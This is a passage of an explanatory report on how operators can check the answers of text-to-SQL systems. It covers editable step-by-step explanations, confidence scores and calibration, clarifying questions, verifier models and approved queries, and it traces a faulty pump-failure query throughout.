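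A language model could write smoother sentences, but nothing would guarantee that they matched the query. If a model that had also seen the question explained the faulty pump query, it might write "This counts the pumps at North that had a seal failure". That describes what the planner wanted, but the query counts work orders. The rule produces "the number of records" every time, even when the model has misread the question. The rules also record which part of the query each phrase came from, and an interface needs this link to find the part that an edit should change.

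The guarantee covers only the step from query to text. Someone has to supply readable names for the columns, and a misleading name will appear in the explanation. The rules also can't add what the query doesn't contain, such as the plant's definition of a seal failure.

### From an edited sentence back to SQL

When the user edits a step, STEPS compares the old and new sentences phrase by phrase. If the user has only replaced a column, table or value, or added or removed a returned column, the program makes the same change in the SQL. For anything more complicated, a small trained model rewrites only the corresponding SQL clause. The program then reassembles the query. If the new clause uses a table that is new to the query, the program joins it through the connecting column.

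In tests, the small model reproduced the right clause 90.6% of the time, so an edit can also produce a wrong clause. The user needs to see a fresh explanation of the new query, because their edited sentence records only what they asked for, which may differ from what the query does.

Tian and colleagues first tested the mechanism with a program acting as a perfect user. The program compared each query with the correct one, found every wrong step and worded the correction. These corrections raised accuracy on the Spider benchmark from 57.6% to 97.9%, compared with 64.7% when a simulated user had DIY's menus, which can replace an item in the query but can't add a missing step. The figures show what each interface allows a user to fix, but not whether a real user would find the error.

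*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, makes the steps easier to check against the data. The group built it after three people in a pilot of STEPS struggled to find the columns that the explanations mentioned and to understand joins. When the user points at a column name in a step, SQLucid opens the right table and highlights the column. When the user clicks on a step's number, SQLucid shows the intermediate result after that step. It builds a temporary query from all the steps up to that one and runs it on the full database, which avoids the confusion that DIY's samples caused. For a question about the cheapest flight from Los Angeles to Honolulu, the first step shows every flight, the second shows only the flights on that route, and the third shows the lowest price.

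### The pump query as an editable explanation

With the STEPS rules and SQLucid's intermediate results, the planner's faulty query would look roughly like this:

| Step | Explanation | Result after this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In table work orders | every work order in the table |
| 2 | Keep the records where the site is North, the failure is seal and the reported date is between 1 July and 30 September 2026 | W1, W2, W3 |
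| 3 | Return the number of records | 3 |

A careful reader could notice the first error, because step 3 counts records and the planner asked about pumps. The result after step 2 makes the error easier to see, since it lists P-11 twice. The planner can change step 3 to "Return the number of different pumps". The answer then drops to 2, which is still wrong because the second error remains.

The second error isn't visible in the wording, because "The site is North" is exactly what the planner asked for. Only the data show that some work orders have no site. SQLucid's intermediate results do contain the evidence, but it is hard to spot because W5 and W7 appear after step 1, among every work order the plant has ever entered, and step 2 removes them.

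It would help if the interface gave each condition its own step and applied the site condition last. The planner would see seven work orders for the quarter, then the six that were seal failures, then the three of those at North. The list of six is short enough to read, and it shows that W5 and W7 have no site recorded. The source records behind the answer would not include these two, because the site condition filters them out.

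Once the planner has seen the blanks, they can fix the query by writing "the site in the asset register is North" in step 2. The system then has to add the register to the query, which returns 4 with both edits. Its explanation now begins "In table work orders and table asset register". The published rules describe a join only as "and table", without naming the columns that link the two tables. A bad join would therefore have the same explanation as a good one, and the planner could detect it only from the repeated rows in the intermediate result.

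Missing steps are harder to notice than wrong ones. In SQLucid's example, a social scientist asks which airport had the most flights to the most popular destination during the first quarter of 2022. The system interprets "first quarter" as January and ignores the year. She corrects the month, adds a step for the year and is convinced that the result is right. But her corrections apply only to the first half of the query, which finds the destination, so the second half still counts flights from each airport without a date limit. Although no sentence on the screen is false, the answer may still be wrong if she wanted only the flights from that quarter, as the wording suggests.

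### The test of SQLucid

The best evidence for editable steps is an experiment with 30 university students, 15 of whom had never used SQL. Each student used three tools in random order: SQLucid, DIY and MISP, an older system that asks the user questions. The experimenters rebuilt DIY and MISP with the same visual style and query-writing model as SQLucid, so differences in appearance or model quality should not explain the results. The 48 tasks came from Spider and ranged from easy to extra hard. Participants had ten minutes with each tool for eight tasks, two at each difficulty level.

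| Tool | Tasks finished, of 8 | Finished correctly, of 8 | Correct share of finished tasks | Confidence, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 5.6 | 85% | 6.4 |
| DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 67% | 5.3 |
| MISP | 3.0 | 1.6 | 56% | 3.8 |

SQLucid's lead over DIY was largest on the two extra-hard tasks in each session, of which participants solved an average of 1.1 with SQLucid and 0.4 with DIY. With SQLucid, people who had never used SQL did almost as well as the five experts, getting an average of 5.4 tasks right, compared with 5.9. This is encouraging for operators, but five experts are too few to establish that the groups perform equally well.

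Tian and colleagues describe the gain as a rise from 48% to 85%, because the model's first query was already right in 48% of the tasks. But the 85% leaves out tasks that participants skipped or didn't reach. Of all eight tasks, participants got about 70% right with SQLucid, 44% with DIY and 20% with MISP. They would have got about 50% right by accepting every first query unread. Checking was therefore well worth the time with SQLucid, but under a ten-minute limit, participants using DIY or MISP got fewer answers right than if they hadn't checked at all.

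The baselines, DIY and MISP, were weak, since an earlier experiment had found that neither helped people significantly more than repairing the SQL by hand. No group saw the answer alone, as NaLIR's participants did in one condition, so the study didn't measure how much the steps contributed. It also didn't separate wrong queries that people caught from correct ones that they broke, which is needed to distinguish appropriate reliance from trust. Participants using SQLucid still submitted about one wrong answer each as finished, and they rated their confidence for the session at 6.4 out of 7.

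A smaller study with eight people removed SQLucid's features one at a time. With the written steps alone, 81.6% of finished tasks were correct. Adding highlighting and intermediate results raised this to 84.3%, increased the number of finished tasks from 4.9 to 6.4, and made people more confident. So most of the accuracy seems to come from the editable text, while the extra features mainly save time. The earlier study of STEPS, which had 24 participants and the same format, is consistent with this. Without the extra features, 86% of finished tasks were correct, compared with 68% for DIY and 57% for MISP.

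Participants in both studies had an easier job than an operator would. A written task told them exactly what to find, whereas the planner has only a question in mind and may not have decided whether two repairs to one pump count once or twice. When *SQLucid*'s first author attempted 100 tasks, five failed because of misunderstandings. In one, the query looked for citizens whose citizenship was "French", but the database stored "France". Like "the site is North", that step reads well in English but doesn't match the data. The model in these studies was also far weaker than current ones, and people have much less reason to read every step when one in twenty first queries is wrong than when half are.

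There is little evidence from newer interfaces. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, had 20 people complete 12 queries each with SQL-LLM, a language-model interface, or with Snowflake, a platform for writing SQL. The average time was 418 seconds with SQL-LLM and 629 with Snowflake. This suggests that asking in plain language is faster than writing SQL, but the comparison doesn't test whether editable steps help people catch wrong answers.

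### Repair by dialogue and by free text

Editing a step is only one way to repair an answer. Li and Rafiei (2017), in *Natural Language Data Management and Interfaces*, distinguish systems that ask the user to rephrase the question from systems that let the user correct how the program parsed it. Rephrasing is simpler to build, but the user has to guess which words caused the error, and the new wording may introduce a different one.

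DialSQL (2018) and MISP (2019) prompt the user to check low-confidence parts of a query as the model generates it. For example, MISP may show a yes-or-no question about whether a certain column belongs in the query, and the answer changes the probabilities the model uses to generate the rest. The operator doesn't have to find the error, which helps someone in a hurry. But high-confidence errors trigger no question, so the planner may never be asked about a query that counts work orders as if they were pumps. Half of the participants in the STEPS study also called MISP's way of asking for feedback inefficient, and one complained, "I have to keep answering yes or no questions".

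NL-EDIT (2021) lets users describe a correction in their own words, such as "count each pump only once", and a trained model converts it into changes to the query. This is the most natural method, and it allows corrections that no menu would offer. However, the model has to work out which part of the query to change as well as how to change it, whereas editing a step already shows which part the user means. The STEPS team could not get NL-EDIT to run, so no user study compares the two. In the simulated test, they compared NL-EDIT's published accuracy of 66.6% with 97.9% for STEPS, but the STEPS figure came from a program that was given the correct query.

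Current models interpret typed corrections much better than models did in 2021, so operators have less reason to edit a step instead. The steps still show the operator when something needs correcting. They also show what else a correction changed, which matters because a model that rewrites a whole query to fix one part may break another. An interface could combine the two methods by accepting the correction as free text, regenerating the steps by rule and marking those that differ. With either method, the correction applies only to the current answer unless the system saves it for later users.

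None of these methods shows the operator which steps to check first. Seven of the 30 participants in the SQLucid study asked for a confidence score beside each step so they could concentrate on the doubtful steps.

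## Showing doubt and withholding weak answers

A confidence score would help operators choose which answers to check, since nobody can check them all. Suppose a planner asks 40 questions a day, the system is right 95% of the time and each check takes five minutes. Checking every answer would take more than three hours and turn up two errors. If both errors were usually among the four answers with the lowest scores, the planner could usually catch them in 20 minutes by checking only those four.

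The system can also withhold its weakest answers, because a warning protects only the people who see it. A planner may copy a doubtful figure into a report without its warning. Sometimes no one reads the answer before software uses it, and most use of ChatEHR now goes through programmatic connections. An automated process can pass on the strong answers and send the weak ones to a person.

When an interface shows source records or editable steps, the operator still has to find the error. An interface that shows doubt or withholds weak answers relies instead on a confidence score to flag errors. That score must be low when an answer is wrong, even though the system has no correct answer for comparison.

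### Where a confidence score comes from

One way to estimate confidence in a generated query is to use the model's token probabilities. A model writes a query in small pieces called tokens and gives each a probability. Multiplying these probabilities penalises long queries. For example, 30 tokens at 0.98 each have a product of 0.55, though their average is still 0.98. But an average can hide one very doubtful token, such as the name of the wrong column. In *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025) improved both the product and the average by ignoring tokens that don't affect the result, such as extra spaces, and by pooling equivalent ones, such as `!=` and `<>`. Some providers don't release token probabilities, so this method can't be used with their models.

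A system can also ask the model to state its confidence, from 0 to 100, when it writes the query. This is the easiest method, but it performed worst in the published tests. On BIRD, the stated confidence of four older models differed from their accuracy by 52 to 59 percentage points on average. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) had GPT-4o-mini review and revise its own queries. The model's stated confidence averaged 97%, but only 47% of the revised queries were right.

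A third source is a judge model, a verifier that estimates how likely the finished query is to be right. The system can use this estimate to decide whether to show the answer.

The last source is agreement among repeated runs. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and compares the results. If the runs return different numbers, at most one can be right. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* also describes composite scores that combine agreement with token probabilities.

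### Calibration, AUROC and coverage

A score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bands by score, find the gap between the score and the share correct in each band, and average the gap across the bands. They call the result expected calibration error. A calibrated score can still be useless for choosing which answers to check. For example, a system that is right 95% of the time could give every answer a score of 0.95 and be perfectly calibrated.

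AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.4. Of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer scores higher in four and ties in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

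Both studies of confidence scores tested GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, with these AUROCs:

| Source of the score | Richardson | Entezari Maleki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, averaged | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities, adjusted for SQL | not tested | 0.83 |
| The model's own statement | 0.64 (after revising its query) | 0.58 |
| Agreement among results | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Judge model | 0.72 to 0.78 | not tested |

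Stated confidence is a weak signal in both studies, but their figures for agreement among sampled answers are far apart, even though the model and benchmark are the same. The studies used different sets of questions and different sampling procedures, so an organisation can't assume that its own system will match a published AUROC.

Coverage is the share of questions for which the system shows an answer. Raising the threshold for showing answers usually lowers the error rate among those shown, but also lowers coverage. GPT-4o-mini was right on only 45% of Richardson's questions. Using all the signals together, including judges from two providers, he set a threshold that aimed for an error rate of at most 30% among the answers shown. The system then answered 27% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong. No threshold based on agreement alone met the target.

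### Five runs of the pump question

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, compare two ways of turning repeated runs into a score. Both start by grouping the runs that return the same result. The first measures how widely the results are spread, using entropy. If there are K runs and p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of runs in each group, then:

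H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

entropy score = 1 − H / log K

The score is 1 if every run returns the same result and 0 if every run returns a different one. The second measure is agreement with the answer that the operator sees:

agreement = (number of runs whose result matches the shown answer) / K

The shown answer counts as one of the K runs. Suppose the system runs the pump question five times. Four queries count work orders at North and return 3. The other counts different pumps and returns 2. The system shows 3. With natural logarithms:

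H = −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) ≈ 0.50

entropy score = 1 − 0.50 / 1.61 ≈ 0.69

agreement = 4/5 = 0.8

If the system had shown 2 instead, the entropy score would still be 0.69, because it depends only on the sizes of the groups, but agreement would fall to 0.2. Agreement is therefore the more sensible measure for deciding whether to show a particular answer. In practice the choice matters little, because the shown answer is rarely the one that differs from the rest. When Venkat and Anjali matched results in the same way for both measures, AUROC differed by less than 0.02.

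In the system studied, an agreement of 0.8 is enough to show an answer without a warning if no other check finds a problem. The planner would see 3, but the right answer is 4. All five queries take the site from the work orders, where it is blank for P-22 and P-25, so both of the results they return are wrong.

### An audit of a production score

Venkat and Anjali's paper, from October 2026, is an audit of a score that their company uses to show an answer, show it with a warning or withhold it. The company had set the weights and thresholds by judgement and had never measured how well they worked. The score is a weighted average of up to five parts:

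| Part | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.30 | Whether the tables exist, the joined columns share enough values, and no stand-in code such as −1 appears as a real value |
| Numbers | 0.20 | Whether the numbers in the text appear in the query results |
| Safety | 0.20 | The lower of the entropy score and a checklist for unsupported claims and other faults |
| Retrieval | 0.20 | Not measured in the audit |
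| Completeness | 0.10 | The share of the question's parts that the answer covers, according to a judge model |

The system shows answers that score 0.80 or more, shows those from 0.60 up to 0.80 with a warning, and withholds the rest. A serious fault, such as a reference to a table that doesn't exist, caps the score at 0.59, so the system withholds the answer even if it does well on the other parts of the score.

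GPT-5.1 answered each of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set five times. The audit scored the first answer and used the other four only to measure agreement. Of the 1,515 answers with a usable label, 72.9% were right. The designed score had an AUROC of 0.624. Using it to withhold answers blocked 43.7% of the wrong ones but also 35.7% of the correct ones, so about seven in ten withheld answers were right.

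Commentary around the answers caused most of the damage to the score. The production prompt told the model to enrich every answer with comparisons and interpretation, so it added remarks such as the claim, based on a single count, that a superpower "appears frequently in the dataset". Any unsupported claim reduced the checklist to zero and triggered the 0.59 cap. Because the safety part took the lower of its two inputs, the agreement signal then had no effect on the score. This happened to 30% of the answers, and 71.9% of those were right, about the same as for all answers. Agreement alone would have reached an AUROC of 0.721.

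The score was much better at catching planted errors than real ones, so planted errors are a poor guide to how a score will perform in use. Venkat and Anjali took correct answers and inserted eight kinds of fault, 60 of each. The system withheld every answer with an invented table, a bad join, a stand-in code or a wrong number. It withheld 70% to 90% of answers with faults that only a judge could detect, such as a wrong time window, but it had also withheld over a third of the same answers when they were correct.

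### The rule frozen before the second test

The audit's results suggested a simpler rule that starts from agreement and lets the other checks only lower it:

- If a table is missing, a join is bad or a stand-in code appears as a value, the score is agreement or 0.59, whichever is lower.
- If a number in the text has no source, there is too little evidence, a judge finds fault with the answer itself, or the answer covers less than half of the question, the score is agreement or 0.79, whichever is lower.
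- Otherwise, the score is agreement.

With five runs, the system shows an answer without a warning if at least four results match, shows it with a warning if three match, and withholds it if two or fewer match. Venkat and Anjali froze the rule's code, thresholds and hypotheses on 29 September 2026, before generating any answers for Spider, the benchmark they used for the second test, so that they could not adjust the rule to fit the new results.

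On 983 labelled Spider answers, AUROC rose from 0.566 with the designed score to 0.725 with the frozen rule. The share of correct answers withheld fell from 49.0% to 8.8%. The counts, given as right / wrong, show what this would mean for users:

| Rule | Shown | Shown with a warning | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed score | 459 / 30 | 5 / 3 | 446 / 40 |
| Frozen rule | 692 / 31 | 138 / 16 | 80 / 26 |
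| Agreement alone | 849 / 40 | 27 / 7 | 34 / 26 |

The frozen rule is clearly better than the designed score, though part of the gain comes from withholding fewer answers overall. It withheld 26 of the 73 wrong answers, while the designed score withheld 40. If the designed score had withheld only 26 wrong answers, it would still have withheld about 31% of the correct ones.

The extra checks added little on Spider. Compared with agreement alone, they removed 157 right answers and nine wrong ones from the group shown without a warning, and they withheld no additional wrong answers. Agreement alone also had a slightly higher AUROC (0.749), but the difference was within the margin of error. The checks may help more on messy company records, where missing tables and stand-in codes are more common than in a benchmark.

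For operators, the larger problem is that errors are rare. On Spider, 92.6% of GPT-5.1's answers were right. Even with the frozen rule, 80 of the 106 withheld answers were right, and 31 of the 73 wrong answers appeared without a warning. A planner who learns that most withheld answers were right has a reason to ask for them anyway.

### Who decides which answers were right

All these percentages depend on labels, most of which GPT-5.4 assigned by comparing each answer with the benchmark's reference. Venkat and Anjali used a model because exact matching marks some good answers wrong, such as 83% when the reference is 0.83. After they rebuilt the labeller, the measured accuracy on the September BIRD run rose from 72.9% to 82.6%, although GPT-5.1's answers were the same. Two people checked ten Spider answers without seeing the labels and agreed with GPT-5.4 on all ten, but ten answers are far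 too few to validate the rest of the labels.

The main comparison doesn't depend on the labeller. With exact matching, which uses no model, the frozen rule still beat the designed score on Spider, by 0.669 to 0.551. There are other reasons for caution. The researchers founded the company that sells the system. They also lost the original test software and rebuilt it, with new judging and labelling prompts, after freezing the rule. Spider also produced fewer than the 100 wrong answers they had set in advance as the minimum for a precise result.

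Labels matter even more when a company promises a maximum error rate. Conformal risk control uses questions with known answers to set the threshold, so that the chance of returning a wrong answer to similar new questions stays below a chosen limit. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) set the limit at 10% for several models that specialise in SQL. Two SQL experts judged the answers of two of these models and found that the models had returned wrong answers to 20.0% and 17.2% of the questions.

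The threshold was too lenient because the calibration labels were too lenient. A query counted as right if it returned the same result as the reference on one database, and two different queries can do that by chance. For example, counting work orders and counting pumps give the same total in any quarter when no pump fails twice. Testing the queries on many databases was stricter, but it rejected many answers that the experts didn't consider wrong. An organisation that wants to rely on such a threshold therefore needs labels from people who know its data.

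### When every run makes the same mistake

Agreement shows only whether the model interprets a question the same way each time. Venkat and Anjali illustrate the problem with an organisation that asks how many of its sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The query counts the rows whose location column names the state and returns 2, but the true answer is 213. The organisation stopped filling in that column years ago, and the state now appears only at the start of each site's identifier.

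If all five runs use the location column, the entropy score and agreement are both 1. The automatic checks also find nothing wrong, because the table exists, the arithmetic is right and the number in the text matches the result. The system would show the answer without a warning, and more runs wouldn't help.

Simple questions, such as the pump and chemical counts, are especially prone to this. Richardson found that agreement was better at separating right answers from wrong ones on questions that needed ratios, nesting or conditional logic (AUROC 0.69) than on simpler questions (0.64), where the model often gave the same wrong answer every time.

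Better models and better context may make agreement less useful. In *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026), a study of clinical database questions, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers seemed to be consistent. The study also measured instability, which is how much answers vary once the interpretation of the question is fixed. When GPT-OSS, an open-weight model, received retrieved material to help it write the queries, the median instability of its wrong answers fell from 0.296 to 0.025, slightly below the median of 0.030 for its correct answers.

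Adding a second model can remove some of the false consensus. Venkat and Anjali also gave each Spider question to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its result differed from GPT-5.1's for 28% of the answers. GPT-5.1 was right on 81% of those, compared with 92.6% overall. Using the second model to break ties raised the AUROC of agreement from 0.749 to 0.800. However, a second model that sees only the same tables may well use the same abandoned location column.

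Repeated runs also cost more money and take longer. Five runs use about five times as many tokens as one. On BIRD, using a slower, discounted service, the median question took 18 seconds even with the five runs in parallel.

### Asking a question instead of withholding the answer

Withholding a weak answer leaves the planner with nothing, even when a short reply from the planner could settle the doubt. Human experts often ask for such replies. *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) cites a dataset of 2,459 conversations in which people asked SQL experts for data. In 31.9% of them, at least one request needed clarification.

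Asking the user a question helps only if the request is ambiguous. For example, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi consider a request for the number of patients over 18 with atopic dermatitis, where "over 18" could mean the patient's age now or at diagnosis. Their method has a model write several interpretations of a request and then several queries for each. If the interpretations differ but each gives stable answers, the system should ask the user. If the answers vary within one interpretation, the model is unstable and a person should review the query. In a test under realistic conditions, the quarter of answers with high scores for both ambiguity and instability contained 51% of the errors, although 91% of the answers in that group were right.

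*PleaSQLarify* chooses its questions by how much doubt the reply should remove. It generates up to 50 candidate queries, groups them by result and calculates the expected information gain of each possible question:

gain = H before the question − average H after the reply

The average weights each reply by its probability. For the five pump runs, split 0.8 to 0.2, H is 0.72 bits (using base-2 logarithms). Asking "Should a pump that failed twice count once?" separates the two groups completely, so the gain is 0.72 bits. A question about the dates would gain nothing, because all five queries use the same dates.

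If the planner says yes, the remaining queries agree and the system shows 2, which is still wrong. The system never asks which record of the site to use, because none of the five queries used the asset register. A method that builds its questions from the model's own candidates can't ask about an interpretation that none of them includes. In a study with 12 participants, Chan and colleagues found that the interface helped people recognise interpretations they hadn't anticipated. However, it showed the choices as pieces of SQL, so an operator would need a plain-language version.

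Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARCS*, tested a design that would suit operators better. The system finds each ambiguous phrase in a question and offers its possible meanings as multiple-choice options, or a slider for a vague threshold such as "high". For "How many GitHub issues are opened in 2025?", the user could choose whether to include issues that someone reopened that year. The result updates after each choice, so the user can see how much that choice changes it.

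Hu and colleagues tested 23 models on 311 tasks, with a simulated user who knew the intended meaning. GPT-5 did best, with 57.9% of its final answers right, and the newer GPT-6 Sol reached 51.8%. GPT-6 Sol got 74.6% right when it received the correct interpretation at the start, so a large part of the difficulty was working out what to ask. GPT-6 Sol identified every ambiguity and all its possible meanings in only 41% of tasks. Models also flagged ambiguities that did not exist, and none identified exactly the right set in more than 14% of tasks. The three models analysed by type of ambiguity were all poor at noticing ambiguity in how to calculate a result, the kind that matters when counting pumps or work orders.

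Eight people compared the multiple-choice design with a system that asked its questions in chat. They rated the effort at 2.6 out of 7 with multiple choice and 3.5 with chat, and were about equally confident in the results. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that healthcare professionals found a database assistant more usable when it could hold a conversation and ask questions, and that the extra exchanges didn't make them more anxious. Neither finding shows that people ended up with more correct answers. Simulated users also always have a definite goal, but real users may reply wrongly or ambiguously, as *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) points out.

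Too many questions would bring back the tedious dialogues that Shneiderman warned about in 1978. *AskWise* (2026) asks only when the reply could change the answer. In its example, a user asks for total revenue. Three completed orders add up to $100, and a pending order has no recorded amount. If that amount is $50, the total is $100 or $150 depending on whether the user wants to include pending orders, so the question matters. If the amount is $0, the total is $100 either way and there is no need to ask.

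*AskWise* considers gaps in the data as well as different readings of the question, which is what the pump question needs. If the system tried possible sites for the two work orders with blank sites, it would find that the answer depends on them. It could then ask the planner, who can answer, whether P-22 and P-25 are at North. Correcting both the sites and the double count would give 4.

Models may rarely ask clarifying questions unless they are trained or instructed to. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) tested one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on many kinds of vague requests. Two human readers judged that at least 96% of a sample of these requests needed a clarifying question, but without special instructions the model asked one about 2% of the time. Designers therefore have to train or instruct the model to ask, or use a separate program to decide when it should.

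Clarifying questions can also make people less careful. In the experiment in *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who had answered such questions spent less time reviewing the response and were more willing to use it unchanged. They were also more likely to leave an error uncorrected if it concerned something the system had asked about. For example, a planner who has just told the system to count each pump once may be less likely to notice if it still counts P-11 twice.

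## Checking by machine against approved definitions

Source records, editable steps and confidence scores all depend on the operator noticing a problem and acting on it. The fourth view is that operators are unreliable as the final check. Each operator sees only their own answers, so the same error can mislead a dozen people who each see it once. A program can check every answer before anyone reads it.

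Some doubts also need to be settled by someone other than the planner. For example, the plant's reliability engineers should decide whether a seal replaced at a routine inspection counts as a failure. If each planner decides alone, in a clarifying dialogue or by editing a query, they will produce conflicting reports on the same quarter. When the owners of a definition correct it once, the correction applies to every later answer that uses it, including answers to people who would never have noticed the error.

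### Two ways to test a query

*Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiers built at Google for the first half of this programme. Each verifier receives the operator's question, the generated query and a description of the tables. It runs in a new session of the model, without seeing how the query was generated, because models tend to overlook their own mistakes.

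The usual method is a direct critique, which asks the model whether the query fits the question. Alrashed and colleagues compare it with two longer methods. The first, round-trip critique, translates the query back into a question:

1. A model reads the SQL and the table descriptions, but not the operator's question, and writes the question that the query answers.
2. A second call compares the two questions and scores their match from 1 to 5.
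3. The verifier rejects the query if the score is below 4.

The second method, synthetic execution, works like a software test:

1. A model reads the operator's question and the table descriptions. It invents a few rows of data and works out the answer to the question on those rows.
2. The database runs the generated query on the invented rows.
3. The verifier rejects the query if the two answers differ.

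Inventing a small example with an obvious answer is easier for a model than writing error-free SQL. Real rows would be less useful, because a production database is often too large for the model to read and a random sample may contain nothing relevant. Invented rows can also include awkward cases, such as duplicates, zeros and blanks.

For the faulty pump query, the round trip would produce a question like "How many work orders at the North site reported a seal failure in the third quarter of 2026?" A strict comparison should show that the query counts work orders instead of pumps. It would not catch the blank sites, because that fault doesn't affect the question's wording.

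Synthetic execution can catch either error, but only with the right invented rows. In these three tests every repair is a seal failure in the right quarter, and the asset register lists both pumps at North:

| Invented work orders | Right answer | Faulty query returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A twice, pump B once, all marked North | 2 | 3 | reject |
| Pump A once, marked North; pump B once, site blank | 2 | 1 | reject |
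| Pump A twice, marked North; pump B once, site blank | 2 | 2 | accept |

The repeat repair in the first test exposes the counting error, and the blank in the second exposes the wrong source for the site. The third test contains both the repeat repair and the blank, and the two errors cancel out. Several small databases are therefore safer than one that combines every difficulty, and Alrashed and colleagues have the model generate more than one.

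The second test also depends on the model including a blank site in the test data and treating the register as the authority on where a pump is. Alrashed and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee coverage of blanks and boundary values. Invented data can also mislead. In one of their cases, the model entered −1 for superheroes' unknown heights, which distorted the average that the query was supposed to reproduce.

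### How many errors the verifiers catch

Alrashed and colleagues tested the methods with Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions from Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, a smaller benchmark built on eight databases from data-science competitions. The wrong queries came from a strong text-to-SQL system, so they were plausible and close to correct. A combination of methods flags a query if any one of them rejects it.

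| Method | Wrong queries flagged | Correct queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 22.5% | 6.2% |
| Round-trip critique | 34.2% | 15.8% |
| Synthetic execution | 40.5% | 16.9% |
| Round trip and synthetic execution | 59.8% | 30.5% |
| All three | 63.6% | 32.6% |

The headline figure of 64% of errors flagged comes from the last row, which also shows false alarms on almost a third of the correct queries. The round trip and synthetic execution complement each other, since together they missed 40% of the wrong queries, close to the 39% expected if their misses were unrelated. Running both takes four model calls and over 90 seconds, a long wait for a planner who wants one number.

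In a hand-checked sample, the pair accepted wrong queries that left out a requested column or loosened a condition, for instance by changing an "and" to an "or". The correct queries it rejected often reached the answer in an unusual way or added a harmless clean-up step.

A system can use the verdict to withhold answers. The text-to-SQL system alone answered 73.0% of the questions correctly. With all three checks, it answered 59.2% of the questions, and 83.1% of those answers were right. For every 1,000 questions, the checks would remove 170 of the 270 wrong answers, along with 238 of the 730 right ones. On these figures, withholding answers is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is plausible for a drug dose, but less clear for a stock count that someone will check anyway.

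### When the benchmark is wrong

Some of the alarms counted as false were justified, because the benchmark's reference query was wrong. A question in KaggleDBQA asks how many acres burned in North Carolina in 2006, but its reference query filters for New York. A question in BIRD asks how many cities there are in Orange County, Virginia, but its reference query counts rows instead of distinct cities, the same kind of error as the planner's counting work orders as pumps. The result is right only because no city in that county appears twice. For Loudoun County, which has 36 rows and 16 cities, the same query would return 36.

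Alrashed and colleagues report that over two thirds of apparent failures by the text-to-SQL system came from flawed benchmark labels, but they based this figure on a small sample. They read 90 of the 1,067 reference queries that synthetic execution had rejected, 15 from each of six groups, and judged 63 to be wrong or to belong to an ambiguous question. Weighting the groups by size gives about 63%, with a 99% confidence interval from 34% to 85%. The reference was faulty in 43 of the 45 cases where the verifier had rejected it but accepted the generated query, compared with 20 of the 45 where it had rejected both.

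Correcting for the faulty references lowers synthetic execution's false-alarm rate from 16.9% to about 4%, so the method discards few good answers. But it still accepts about 41% of wrong queries, which is too many for an organisation to tell its operators they can stop checking.

A verifier can also test a query against the real data. Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts* describes Inspect, a preview feature of Genie, the company's assistant for business questions. Inspect writes small SQL statements that check one aspect of the query at a time, such as the filter values, the date range or the join. If it finds a problem, it writes an improved query, compares the two and returns the better one. A small query listing the values in the site column would reveal the blanks even if nobody had thought to look for them, but the plant would still have to specify how to handle them.

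### Approved definitions and queries

That knowledge has to come from the people who own the data. In Genie, domain experts add descriptions, synonyms, business rules and the correct joins between tables. They can also create trusted assets, which are queries or functions with gaps for the details and logic that an author has verified. For the pump question, a plant could approve this one:

```sql
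SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT w.pump)
FROM work_orders w JOIN assets a ON a.pump = w.pump
WHERE a.site = :site
  AND w.failure = :failure
  AND w.reported BETWEEN :start AND :end;
```

The model only has to choose the query and fill in the site, the kind of failure and the two dates. Everyone who asks about North in the third quarter gets the answer 4, however they word the question, as long as the model chooses this query.

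Snowflake, another large data platform, lets customers build a collection of approved questions and answers. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository*, each entry pairs a plain question, such as "What was the profit from California last month?", with its SQL, and can include who verified it and when. To create an entry, someone asks the question, inspects the generated query and its result, edits the query until it works, and saves it. When a user later asks something similar, Cortex Analyst, Snowflake's question-answering service, uses the approved query to generate a new one. The query that runs may therefore differ from the approved one, whereas a trusted asset in Genie keeps its logic.

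The system can also learn a general definition from an approved query. Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries* gives the example of a query for last month's active users. Cortex Analyst can extract the meaning of "active" from the SQL and suggest it as a reusable filter for other questions. Similarly, the system could learn from the pump query that a pump's site comes from the register, which would also correct its answers about bearings.

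The platforms differ in how they mark an approved answer. Genie labels a response that used a trusted asset, according to Databricks' *Use trusted assets in AI/BI Genie spaces* (June 2025). Snowflake's programming interface identifies the verified query in a field called "confidence", so a company that builds its own screen must decide whether to show it to operators. Lightdash, a smaller analytics platform, puts a badge on a chart after someone with the Admin or Developer role reviews it and clicks a checkmark. Its AI agents then prioritize that chart when answering similar questions.

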